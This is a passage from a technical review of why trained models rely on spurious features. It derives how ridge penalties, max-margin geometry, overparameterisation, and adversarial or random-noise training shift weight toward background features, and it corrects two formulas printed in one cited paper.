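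Without a penalty, the fitted weights equal the true weights plus a term that depends on the label noise. The true weights on the spurious features are zero and the noise averages out, so the expected value of C is exactly zero. This requires a unique solution, which takes at least 2d examples. In any one training set C can differ from zero by chance, but if n grows faster than d, its size is at most of order log d/√d.

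With a penalty λ > 0, and with n and d growing in proportion, C approaches

θᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻¹PΣθ

where θ holds the true weights and P keeps the spurious coordinates and sets the others to zero. The number κ is an effective penalty, which solves

1 − λ/κ = tr((Σ + κI)⁻¹Σ) / n

The value of κ would equal λ with unlimited data but is larger with limited data, so a shortage of examples acts like a stronger penalty. For example, with 2,000 training examples and 400 pairs of features like the pair above, each with correlation 0.5, a penalty of λ = 0.375 gives κ = 0.5. The resulting C is the same as with a penalty of 0.5 and unlimited data.

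The covariance of the spurious features matters because a feature with large variance needs only a small weight to move the prediction, so the penalty hardly reduces that weight. In the two-feature example with λ = 1 and ρ² = 0.5, C rises from 0.14 to 0.20 to 0.25 as the spurious feature's variance rises from 1 to 2 to 4. Bombari and Mondelli connect this to the idea that models tend to rely on simple features. A plain blue background varies mainly in a few directions across images, which gives its covariance a few very large eigenvalues. Their upper bound on C rises with the largest eigenvalue of this covariance and falls as the spurious features vary more independently of the core ones, measured by the smallest eigenvalue of the spurious features' covariance once the core features are fixed.

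In simulations with d = 400 and n = 2,000, C followed both trends. But the simulations don't isolate the effect of variance, because raising the largest eigenvalue also strengthened the correlation between the core and spurious features. In a test on photographs of boats and trucks, Bombari and Mondelli treated the central square of each image as the core feature and added random noise to the border, which made the border's covariance more even. As they added more noise, C fell, consistent with the simulations, and the error on test images of the same kind rose.

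That last result reflects a general conflict between minimizing test error and avoiding reliance on spurious features. If the core features are uncorrelated with unit variance and n is large enough relative to d, the λ that minimizes test error lies in a range where C is positive and still rising with λ. Someone who tunes λ on data from the training distribution will therefore choose a model that relies on the spurious features.

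Training without a ridge penalty doesn't always stop a model from relying on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide random-features model with no penalty gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with a positive penalty. The size of that equivalent penalty depends on the nonlinearity. For tanh with d = 400 and n = 2,000, it was about 0.05 and C was clearly positive, while for a nearly linear function it was about 0.005 and C was close to zero.

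### Finite training sets and hard examples

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, consider classification tasks in which a model's reliance on the background is especially hard to explain. A linear boundary on the core features separates the classes perfectly, and these features have the same distribution in training and testing. The background takes only two values and is independent of the core features within each class. The model receives the core features and the background as separate inputs.

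In the simplest such task, the core feature equals the label, and the background is +1 or −1 and matches the label in a fraction ζ of examples. The training set contains only four distinct points. The max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example, ignores the background for any ζ below 1. It depends only on where the points are, not on how many copies of each there are.

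Real core features are less regular, and some birds are harder to recognise than others. The group with matching backgrounds is larger, so it will usually contain harder examples. Suppose that its hardest example has a core feature of only 0.5 times the label, while the hardest conflicting example has a core feature of 1 times the label. The max-margin classifier uses the shortest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

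0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs the weights (2, 0). The weights (1.33, 0.33) also satisfy both conditions and have a smaller norm, so the max-margin classifier relies on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew.

They also bound the background's weight in terms of a ratio r. Its numerator is the length of the shortest core-only weights that give the conflicting examples a margin of 1, and its denominator is the same length for the whole training set. With background values of ±1,

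1 − 2√r ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example above, r is 0.5 and the lower bound is negative. The bound is useful only when r is below 0.25. At r = 0.01, the background's weight is at least 0.8, and flipping the background lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6. The model would then misclassify an example with a training margin of 1.

The explanation holds only if fitting a larger training set requires weights with a larger norm. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits and small photographs but did not derive it. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, trace a similar effect to the tails of the noise. Waterbirds has 4,555 matching pictures and 240 conflicting ones. Among 4,555 Gaussian samples, about one is expected to lie more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, while among 240 the same is true at 2.6.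 The larger group therefore reaches further toward the boundary and tilts the max-margin classifier. With uniform noise, both groups nearly reach the same hard limit, so the tilt disappears. For separable data with Gaussian noise, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest improves accuracy on the worst group.

### Training that stops early

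Even without a geometric skew, gradient descent can leave weight on the background. Return to the four-point task, and let w₁ and w₂ start at zero and follow continuous-time gradient descent on the loss exp(−margin). The sum and the difference of the weights then evolve separately:

w₁ + w₂ = log(1 + 2ζt)

w₁ − w₂ = log(1 + 2(1 − ζ)t)

The background weight w₂ approaches ½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)), which also appears in Wang and Wang's equation. This limit is 1.47 for ζ = 0.95. The core weight w₁ grows without limit, but only logarithmically, so the ratio w₂/w₁ falls slowly. It is 0.37 at t = 100, 0.18 at t = 10,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000.

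Early in training, all examples have similar losses, so the majority determines the direction of the first steps. By the time most examples have large margins, the gradients are tiny and correct this early bias slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They prove that, for every task of their type without a geometric skew, the background's share of the score decays in proportion to 1/log t, with a factor that increases with ζ.

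Relying on the spurious feature may do little harm in practice. In the four-point task, the classifier labels all four points correctly at every t > 0. At t = 100, it fails only if a conflicting background is more than 2.7 times as strong as in training.

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set in which every image appeared once with a matching spurious feature and once with a conflicting one. They duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicating points does not move them, so it creates no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated set were more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

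It is less clear how much these skews matter outside such designs. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained small networks on an artificial task with a simple core boundary. The networks lost only about 1% of their accuracy when the correlation disappeared, even when only 1% of the training examples broke it. Lynch, Kaddour and Silva, in *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, removed every source of spurious correlation they could think of from a data set. Classifiers still did worse on data from a new distribution, so the skews can't be the only reason for such failures.

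### Memorising the exceptions

A model with more parameters than training examples can also fit biased data by using the background for most examples and memorising those that conflict with it. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. If N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding weight along one example's noise vector therefore changes that example's score and hardly affects any other, so the model can fit the example this way, but the added weight doesn't help on new data.

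With enough noise features the training data are separable, and the max-margin classifier again uses the shortest weights that give every example a margin of 1. Raising one example's margin by k through memorisation adds k²/s to the squared length of the weights, where s is the squared length of that example's noise vector. Suppose the classifier relies on a noise-free background feature with a weight of 1. Examples that match the background have a margin of 1 and need no memorisation, while conflicting examples have a margin of −1 and each add 4/s. Suppose instead that it relies on the core feature, which has a noise variance of 1, again with a weight of 1. Half of all examples then fall short of the required margin, and memorising them adds an average of 0.5/s per example over the whole training set. In a large training set, relying on the background therefore gives shorter weights when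 fewer than about one in eight examples conflict with it. This figure is only a rough guide, because the max-margin classifier can also use both features.

The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues covers all such mixtures, but only under far more extreme conditions. At least 100 training examples must conflict with the spurious feature, but no more than one in 2,001 may do so, which requires a training set of more than 200,000. The core feature's noise variance must be at least 1, the spurious feature's noise must be very small, and the noise vectors must not be too long. If N is also large enough, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 2/3 on its worst group with high probability. A classifier trained with all groups weighted equally has a worst-group error below 1/4 when data is unlimited, the core noise variance is 1, and there are no noise features and no noise in the spurious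 feature.

The effect also seems to occur with less extreme numbers in practice. In a simulation where 10% of examples conflicted with a much cleaner spurious feature, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every training example had at least 42.4%. Average error fell with model size in both cases.

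The loss used to train all these models already gave the smaller groups more weight. Reweighting doesn't help once the data are separable, because the max-margin classifier is the same whatever weights the examples have. Discarding examples does change the classifier. On CelebA, a set of face photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best result with reweighting was 25.6%, from a small network.

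Noise in the core feature matters here because a noise-free core feature would leave little to memorise. Sreekumar and Boddeti's results with small networks fit this account. Among these networks, larger ones relied more on the spurious feature than smaller ones did when the core feature was too noisy to predict the label perfectly, and less when the core feature was noise-free but had a complicated boundary.

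### Two groups and one classifier

A linear model can also come to rely on a spurious feature when the data have no separate background feature. *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) models two groups of people as two overlapping Gaussian clouds with different centres. Each group has its own linear rule for the correct label, but a single linear classifier with an ℓ2 penalty is trained on both groups. If the rules point partly along the line between the two centres, group membership correlates with the label and takes the place of the background feature.

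In the proportional limit, training reduces to equations for a few numbers, including the overlap of the learned weights with each group's rule and with the direction between the centres. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derive these equations with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and simulations agree with the results.

The classifier can be more accurate on one group than the other even when the same rule determines the labels in both and a perfect linear classifier exists. If one group is much smaller and membership correlates with the label, its accuracy can be less than 80% of the other group's. The gap is wider when there are few examples per input dimension. When the groups are the same size, their accuracies are equal if their variances are equal and unequal otherwise. Even a group that makes up only 10% of the data can have the higher accuracy if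 its variance is low enough.

Training a separate classifier for each group would remove the correlation between membership and label, but it usually hurts the smaller group. When the two rules are similar and the data set isn't too small, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues find that the smaller group gets better accuracy from the shared classifier than from one trained on its own examples.

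## The case that perturbed training data increase spurious reliance

A ridge penalty can make a linear model use a spurious feature that adds no information about the label. Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training has the same effect. Their argument is strong because the learner has unlimited data and finds the exact minimum of its loss, so neither a small sample nor a poor algorithm can explain the result. Ordinary training under the same conditions ignores the spurious features.

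### The adversarial loss in regression

The inputs x are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the label is a number:

y = θ·x + noise

The true weights θ are nonzero only on the core features, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ν² and independent of x. Spurious features correlate with the label only because they correlate with the core features. Their correlation with the core features serves as the data bias ζ. For example, if two features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree in 75% of examples, their correlation is 0.5.

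The attacker can shift the prediction w·x by up to ε‖w‖∗ in either direction. In regression the attacker pushes the prediction further from the label, whichever side it is on. The absolute error therefore grows by ε‖w‖∗, and the squared error becomes

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)²

The error y − w·x is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² = (w − θ)ᵀΣ(w − θ) + ν². Its average absolute value is c₁σ, where c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Expanding the square and averaging gives

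σ² + 2c₁εσ‖w‖∗ + ε²‖w‖∗²

which Moayeri and colleagues rearrange, with c₂ = 1 − c₁², as

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖w‖∗)²

The second form makes it easy to prove that the loss is convex in w, so every local minimum is global. The loss increases with σ, which measures the error on clean inputs, and with the dual norm of the weights. The true weights minimise σ, and zero weights minimise the norm. The optimum usually lies between the two and need not use only the core features.

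Only the averaging step needs Gaussian data. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) use the squared expression above for any finite training set and any attack norm in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, they compared adversarial training with two standard penalties. As the budget varied, the weights under ℓ∞ attacks were almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso, which is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Under ℓ2 attacks, the weights resembled those of ridge regression, except that a large enough budget made every weight exactly zero.

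### ℓ2 attacks and ridge regression

Under an ℓ2 attack, the connection with ridge regression is exact for the Gaussian model. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives

(1 + c₁ε‖w‖₂/σ) Σ(w − θ) + (ε² + c₁εσ/‖w‖₂) w = 0

Dividing by the first bracket turns this into the ridge equation

(Σ + λI)w = Σθ

with

λ = (ε² + c₁εσ/‖w‖₂) / (1 + c₁ε‖w‖₂/σ)

Since σ and ‖w‖₂ depend on w, one has to solve for λ and w together, but the weights are always those of ridge regression with penalty λ. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) had derived the same λ for uncorrelated features of equal variance. In that case the attack only shrinks θ without changing its direction, so a spurious feature gets no weight. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) proved that the optimum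 is a ridge solution for any covariance.

In the earlier ridge example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two features and a penalty of λ = 0.5 gave the weights (0.625, 0.125). An ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.91 produces the same penalty and therefore the same weights. The following table compares this model with one from ordinary training and one trained under the same attack with only the core feature. The last two columns give the losses when the features are no longer correlated at test time.

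| Training | Weights | Clean loss | Loss under attack | Clean loss, no correlation | Loss under attack, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial, core only | (0.74, 0) | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial, both features | (0.625, 0.125) | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

About two thirds of the improvement under attack comes from the spurious feature. When the spurious correlation disappears, the model that uses both features does worse than the ordinary model, even under attack.

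With noise-free labels, none of this happens until the attack strength reaches the lower of two thresholds given by Xing and colleagues, which in this example are 0.69 and 1.40. Below 0.69 the optimum is exactly the true weights, and above 1.40 all weights are zero. Between the thresholds, λ rises from zero to infinity and the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight rises toward 0.5. Label noise removes the lower threshold, because σ can then never reach zero and λ is positive for every ε above zero. The effect may still be tiny. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the weight on the spurious feature is only about 0.007.

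A budget of 0.91 looks large next to features with a standard deviation of 1 because there are only two features. Suppose there are 5,000 independent pairs like this one, all contributing equally to the label. Both thresholds stay the same, and ε = 0.91 still gives the weights within each pair the ratio 5:1. A typical input now has a Euclidean length of about 100, so the perturbation is less than 1% of that length. This meets the condition for an imperceptible attack in *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023), which requires the perturbation to be much smaller than a typical input.

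Dohmatob and Scetbon also show that ridge regression with λ = ε² is close to optimal. The adversarial loss lies between σ² + ε²‖w‖₂² and 1.8 times that amount, because 2σε‖w‖₂ is at most σ² + ε²‖w‖₂². Ridge regression with λ = ε² minimises σ² + ε²‖w‖₂², so its adversarial loss is at most 1.8 times the lowest possible. Their theorem covers every attack norm, with the dual norm in place of ‖w‖₂. Two models with similar losses can still differ in their reliance on the spurious feature. In the noise-free example with ε = 0.5, the exact optimum ignores the spurious feature, while ridge regression with λ = 0.25 gives it a weight of 0.10.

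All these results describe the minimum of the loss, which a training algorithm might not reach. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent with a fresh Gaussian example at every step. For squared loss and ℓ2 attacks, if training converges, the limit is again a ridge solution. Its penalty is the value that the effective regularisation converges to during training, which can depend on the learning rate.

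### Why the attack norm matters

Under an ℓ∞ attack the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and a small weight on the spurious feature is no longer almost free. Suppose that the core feature has variance 1 and the spurious feature has standard deviation k and correlation ρ with it. Start from the weights (a, 0) with a below 1. Raising the core weight slightly lowers σ² at the rate 2(1 − a), while raising the spurious weight lowers it at the rate 2(1 − a)ρk. Both changes add the same amount to the norm, so the spurious feature enters only if

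ρk > 1

With a correlation of 0.5, the spurious feature's scale has to be more than twice the core feature's. Moayeri and colleagues state the condition as the spurious feature having a larger scale, which is necessary but not sufficient in this two-feature case.

When the condition holds, the model can drop the core feature entirely. With ρ = 0.5, k = 3 and noise-free labels, the model uses only the core feature up to ε = 0.78. At ε = 0.99 the weights are (0.44, 0.04), and from ε = 1.19 the weight on the core feature is zero, so the model predicts the label from the spurious feature alone. Above ε = 1.88 both weights are zero. With 5,000 such pairs, each of these budgets is about 71 times smaller, and the model drops the core features once the attacker can shift every feature by 0.017. Because the spurious features are larger, they remain predictive under attacks that overwhelm the core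 features.

An ℓ1 attack, whose budget caps the sum of the absolute changes, has the opposite effect on small weights. The best attack puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm equals that weight's absolute value, and any other weight can grow to the same size without increasing it. In the two-feature example with k = 1, once the core weight has shrunk to a, the model can set the spurious weight to ρ(1 − a), the value that best corrects the remaining error. For a = 0.625 this is 0.19, compared with 0.125 under the ℓ2 attack. The two weights are equal when a falls to a third.

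Moayeri and colleagues explain these differences as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model uses only the core features, the attacker perturbs only those. The spurious features are less predictive but unperturbed, so the model does better by using them too. If the model used only the spurious features, the attacker would perturb those instead, and the core features would become more useful. At equilibrium the model uses both. An ℓ∞ attacker doesn't have to choose, because perturbing one feature leaves the budget for every other feature unchanged. Spreading weight across both kinds of feature then doesn't help the model, unless the spurious features are so large that the attacker's budget barely affects them.

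The game explains well why the norm matters, but it leaves out correlation. A feature that doesn't correlate with the core features gets no weight under any of these attacks, however little the attacker perturbs it, because it cannot reduce the error.

### The five-feature simulation

To see how large the effect is with several features, Moayeri and colleagues minimised the adversarial loss numerically for two core and three spurious features, all built from five independent Gaussian variables. One core feature is the first variable plus half the second, and the other is the second plus half the first. Each spurious feature is a different one of the remaining three variables plus η times the sum of the first two. The researchers rescaled every feature to variance 1 and set the standard deviation of the label noise to 0.1. The correlation between each spurious feature and each core feature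 is 0.32 at η = 0.25 and 0.55 at η = 0.5.

They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the squared weights:

(sum of wⱼ² over spurious features) / (sum of wⱼ² over all features)

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks this share rose with the budget and then levelled off. In the ridge equation for ℓ2 attacks, the weights approach a multiple of Σθ as λ grows. With equal true weights on the two core features, the share therefore approaches 0.16 at η = 0.25 and 0.36 at η = 0.5. Under ℓ1 attacks the plateau doesn't depend on η, because the weights all become equal. With c core features out of m, the share is (m − c)/m, or 0.6 here. Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this formula in further simulations with four and ten core features. So an ℓ1 attack can move most of the weight to weakly correlated features when there are many of them and few core features.

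Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model ignored the spurious features when all features had the same scale. When the spurious features were scaled up, the model began to use them, and it relied on them more at larger attack budgets. The spurious share of the squared weights understates this effect, because a large feature can move the prediction even with a small weight. In the example above with k = 3 and weights (0.44, 0.04), that share is below 1%, yet a typical change in the spurious feature moves the prediction a quarter as much as a typical change in the core feature.

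A last simulation tested how relying on spurious features affects a model when the correlation breaks. For each attack norm, Moayeri and colleagues adversarially trained one model on all five features and another on the core features alone. They used η = 0.25 and, for the ℓ∞ attack, tripled the scale of the spurious features. They then broke the correlation by adding Gaussian noise to the coefficients that define the spurious features. On the training distribution, either model could have the lower clean loss. As the noise increased, the model with all five features consistently deteriorated more. Part of that deterioration may occur because the noise also makes the spurious features larger on average. The table above isolates the effect of the correlation by keeping the variances fixed, and the model that uses both features still loses accuracy.

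### Random noise has the same side effect

Nothing in the ridge argument requires an adversary. Add independent random noise ξ to the inputs during training, with mean zero and variance τ² in each feature. The average squared error of a linear model becomes

average of (y − w·x − w·ξ)² = σ² + τ²‖w‖₂²

The cross term disappears because ξ has mean zero and is independent of x and y. Training with noise is therefore exactly ridge regression with λ = τ², for noise of any size and shape. In the example, the core feature no longer determines the label once it is noisy, so the spurious feature helps as a second noisy measurement of the label.

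Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived a general version for neural networks by expanding the network's output f(x + ξ) to second order in the noise and averaging over the noise. For squared error, this adds two terms, each averaged over the data and multiplied by τ². The first is the squared length of the gradient of f with respect to the input, and the second is the error f(x) − y times the sum of the second derivatives of f. If the network is flexible enough, its best output at each x is close to the average label there, so the errors cancel on average and the second term vanishes to this order, leaving only the gradient penalty. A linear model has the same gradient w everywhere and zero second derivatives, so the approximation becomes the exact identity above.

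Random noise has to be much larger than an attack to produce the same penalty. With 5,000 pairs of features, λ = 0.5 requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 in each feature, which has a total length of about 71, compared with 0.91 for the ℓ2 attack. But noise can increase spurious reliance where an attack would not, because its penalty is an ℓ2 penalty whatever attack the designer has in mind, and it has no threshold. In the two-feature example with equal scales, any amount of random noise makes the model use the spurious feature, which an ℓ∞ attack never does.

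The equivalence also extends to random-features models, with some changes. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, train on many noisy copies of each example. In the proportional limit, as the number of copies grows, the training and test errors approach those of training on clean inputs with a different nonlinearity and the extra penalty

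α‖Fa‖₂² + β‖a‖₂²

Here F holds the fixed first-layer weights and a the output weights, while α and β depend on the nonlinearity and the noise level. Averaging the original nonlinearity over the noise gives a function that meets the conditions for the new one. If the network is linear, β is zero and the first term is Bishop's penalty, since Fa is then the gradient of the output. The theorem relies on an unproved conjecture that certain nonlinear features behave like Gaussian ones, but the simulations agree closely with its predictions. Dhifallah and Lu study a different question with uncorrelated inputs, so they don't measure reliance on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli's work on ridge regression suggests that such a penalty would create such reliance when the inputs are correlated.

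### How far the argument reaches

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes core and spurious features are separate inputs, which suits a bird and its background better than a bird and the colour of the whole picture. They also acknowledge that it describes the expected loss, not the loss on a finite training set. They support the theory with tests on image classifiers, in which adversarial training mostly increased reliance on backgrounds.

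The regression model also cannot show adversarial training reducing spurious reliance, because ordinary training already gives the spurious features zero weight. Moayeri and colleagues note that some of their ℓ∞-trained image networks seemed to rely less on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, and that their theory doesn't explain this. Wang and colleagues also object that analyzing the loss does not fully determine the model's accuracy, and they calculate accuracies for a classifier that already relies on the spurious feature before any attack.

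## The case that the effect depends on the data

When the bird feature is noisy, the best linear classifier already gives weight to the background on clean data, so perturbing the data could either lower or raise that weight. Wang and colleagues find that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on the background when the bias is moderate, and sometimes when it is severe, if the bird is easier to separate than the background. When the bias is severe and the background is easier to separate, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can increase reliance on the background.

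### The one-shot procedure

The data follow the Gaussian model of Wang and Wang, in which the bird feature has class mean μ₁ and noise covariance Σ₁, and the background has μ₂ and Σ₂. Wang and colleagues compare two linear classifiers on clean test data with ζ = 0.5, where plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy. One is the best linear classifier on clean data, with weights Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ for the bird and τΣ₂⁻¹μ₂ for the background. The other has the highest accuracy on the training data after the shift.

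Every waterbird moves by −εΔ and every landbird by +εΔ. The vector Δ = (δ₁, δ₂) contains the signs of the first classifier's weights for an ℓ∞ budget, or the weights rescaled to length 1 for an ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget is again √d times the ℓ∞ budget, so the shifts have the same length under both.

With m₁ = 4, m₂ = 1, ζ = 0.95, one-dimensional features and unit noise, the first classifier has weights (2, 0.69). An ℓ∞ shift with ε = 0.1 moves every waterbird by (−0.1, −0.1), while the ℓ2 shift of equal length moves it by (−0.134, −0.046). The ℓ∞ shift moves the background more than twice as far.

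In both cases the bird feature becomes weaker in every picture. Matching backgrounds also become weaker evidence for the right label, but conflicting backgrounds become stronger evidence for the wrong one, because the shift moves them further from zero.

### Deriving the second classifier

After the shift, the average waterbird picture is

v₊ = (μ₁ − εδ₁, μ₂ − εδ₂) with a matching background

v₋ = (μ₁ − εδ₁, −μ₂ − εδ₂) with a conflicting background

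Landbirds mirror these, so a classifier with weights w has the training accuracy

ζΦ(s₊) + (1 − ζ)Φ(s₋)

where s₊ = w·v₊/√(wᵀΣw) and s₋ = w·v₋/√(wᵀΣw). The slope of Φ at s is proportional to exp(−s²/2). Write g₊ and g₋ for this factor in the two groups. Setting the gradient of the accuracy to zero gives

(wᵀΣw) q = (q·w) Σw, with q = ζg₊v₊ + (1 − ζ)g₋v₋

So Σw must point along q. The length of w doesn't affect accuracy, and dividing q by ζg₊ + (1 − ζ)g₋ leaves the weights

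bird: Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − εδ₁)

background: Σ₂⁻¹(cμ₂ − εδ₂)

with

c = (ζg₊ − (1 − ζ)g₋) / (ζg₊ + (1 − ζ)g₋)

Any ratio of the form (a − b)/(a + b) with positive a and b equals tanh(½ log(a/b)). Since log(g₊/g₋) is −(s₊² − s₋²)/2, this becomes

c = tanh(½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − φ(c)), with φ(c) = (s₊² − s₋²)/4

To write φ out, Wang and colleagues use three numbers that describe the shift:

n₁ = μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ₁

n₂ = μ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹δ₂

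n₃ = δ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ₁ + δ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹δ₂

The first two measure how far the shift moves each feature along the direction that separates its classes, and n₃ is the squared length of Δ in units of the noise. For an ℓ∞ shift of two single-number features with unit noise, n₁ = μ₁, n₂ = μ₂ and n₃ = 2. Inserting the weights gives

w·v₊ + w·v₋ = 2(m₁ − 2εn₁ − cεn₂ + ε²n₃)

w·v₊ − w·v₋ = 2(cm₂ − εn₂)

wᵀΣw = m₁ + c²m₂ − 2εn₁ − 2cεn₂ + ε²n₃

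The difference of two squares is the product of their sum and difference, so

φ(c) = (m₁ − 2εn₁ − cεn₂ + ε²n₃)(cm₂ − εn₂) / (m₁ + c²m₂ − 2εn₁ − 2cεn₂ + ε²n₃)

For the test, the pictures return to their original positions while the weights stay as they are. With V for the denominator of φ, the second classifier's accuracies on clean pictures are

matching: Φ((m₁ − εn₁ + cm₂ − εn₂) / √V)

conflicting: Φ((m₁ − εn₁ − cm₂ + εn₂) / √V)

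At ε = 0, the equation for c becomes the clean-data equation for τ, and the accuracies become the clean ones.

In the example with m₁ = 4, m₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.95, the ℓ∞ shift gives c = 0.725 and weights (1.9, 0.625). The background's weight falls from 0.35 to 0.33 times the bird's. Accuracy on conflicting pictures rises from 94.1% to 94.4%, while accuracy on matching pictures stays at 98.7%.

### Two errors in the printed formulas

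The formulas above differ from two printed in the paper. The printed Theorem 6 has τm₂ and τ²m₂ in φ, where the derivation gives cm₂ and c²m₂. The first line of the appendix derivation correctly uses c, but the next line replaces it with τ. The error makes no difference at ε = 0, where c = τ, but it can reverse the conclusion for a shift. With m₁ = m₂ = 4, ζ = 0.75 and an ℓ∞ shift of ε = 0.1, the correct equation lowers the background's relative weight from 0.111 to 0.106, while the printed one would raise it to 0.26.

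The error probably did not affect the paper's calculations. For weak bias and unit noise, the printed equation implies that a small ℓ∞ shift helps only when m₂ is below 1. Wang and colleagues instead report improvements across a broad range of separabilities, as the corrected equation predicts.

The printed Corollary 7, which gives the group accuracies, has two factors wrong. It uses the error function erf, where Φ(t) = ½(1 + erf(t/√2)). The formula lacks the ½ in front of erf, and under the square root it multiplies only m₁ by 2 instead of the whole expression. As a result, it doesn't reduce to the clean formula at ε = 0, and for m₁ = m₂ = 4 and ζ = 0.9 it would give an accuracy of 148% on matching pictures.

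### When the shift helps

Wang and colleagues solved the equations for unit noise, class means between 0.5 and 3, and ε = 0.01, then mapped the difference in accuracy between the two classifiers. Under moderate bias, ℓ∞ shifts improved distribution robustness for many combinations of means. Under severe bias, ℓ∞ shifts could still improve it when the bird was easier to separate than the background, but both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ shifts could reduce it when the background was easier to separate.

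The corrected formulas reproduce this pattern. The following table shows balanced accuracy on clean test data for an ℓ∞ shift with ε = 0.1 and an ℓ2 shift of the same length.

| m₁ (bird) | m₂ | ζ | Clean training | ℓ2 shift | ℓ∞ shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 97.39% | 97.35% | 97.42% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.95 | 94.91% | 94.48% | 94.73% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 96.38% | 96.30% | 96.52% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 63.0% | 57.8% | 57.9% |

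The largest gain in the table is 0.14 points, while the largest loss is about five points, in the last row, where the first classifier already does worse than chance on conflicting pictures. With the paper's own budget of ε = 0.01, the ℓ∞ shift would gain about 0.003 points in the first row and lose about 0.5 points in the last.

### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ shifts differ

With unit noise, balanced accuracy depends only on r, the background's weight divided by the bird's. This accuracy falls as r moves away from zero in either direction. A shift changes r in two ways.

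Both kinds of shift bring the examples closer to the decision boundary. Only examples near the boundary change sides when the weights change slightly, so they determine the best weights. Matching pictures start further from the boundary, so few of them lie close to it, and a shift increases their density there by a larger factor than it does for conflicting pictures. In the example with m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 1, the ℓ∞ shift raises the density at the boundary by 32% for matching pictures and 21% for conflicting ones. This gives the matching pictures more influence over the second classifier and raises the weight on the background.

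The other effect comes from how the shift is split between the features. An ℓ2 shift is proportional to the first classifier's weights, so it reduces each weight by the same fraction and doesn't change their ratio. An ℓ∞ shift reduces each weight by the same amount, which is a larger fraction of the smaller weight. If the background has the smaller weight, this lowers r.

A small ℓ2 shift has only the first effect, so with unit noise it always increases reliance on the background when ζ is above 0.5. For a small ℓ∞ shift, differentiating the condition for the best weights with respect to ε at ε = 0 shows which effect is larger. The shift reduces reliance on the background if

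(1 − r)(1 + r²) > (1 − τ²) m₂ r(1 + r)

where r = τμ₂/μ₁ is the first classifier's weight ratio.

When bias is weak, r is close to zero and the condition holds. As ζ approaches 1, so does τ, and the right side vanishes. The condition then becomes r < 1, which means μ₂ < μ₁. This is why the more separable feature matters so much under severe bias. If r is 1 or more, the ℓ∞ shift always increases reliance.

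Between these extremes, the condition gives the largest ζ at which a small ℓ∞ shift still helps. This limit is about 0.89 when m₁ = m₂ = 1, 0.86 when m₁ = m₂ = 4, and 0.71 when m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4. When m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 1, the shift helps at every ζ above 0.5.

A more separable bird feature doesn't guarantee a benefit under severe bias, though. For m₁ = 9 and m₂ = 4, which is within the range Wang and colleagues studied, a small ℓ∞ shift helps up to ζ = 0.943 and above 0.9998 but does harm in between. The harm is very small at ζ = 0.95.

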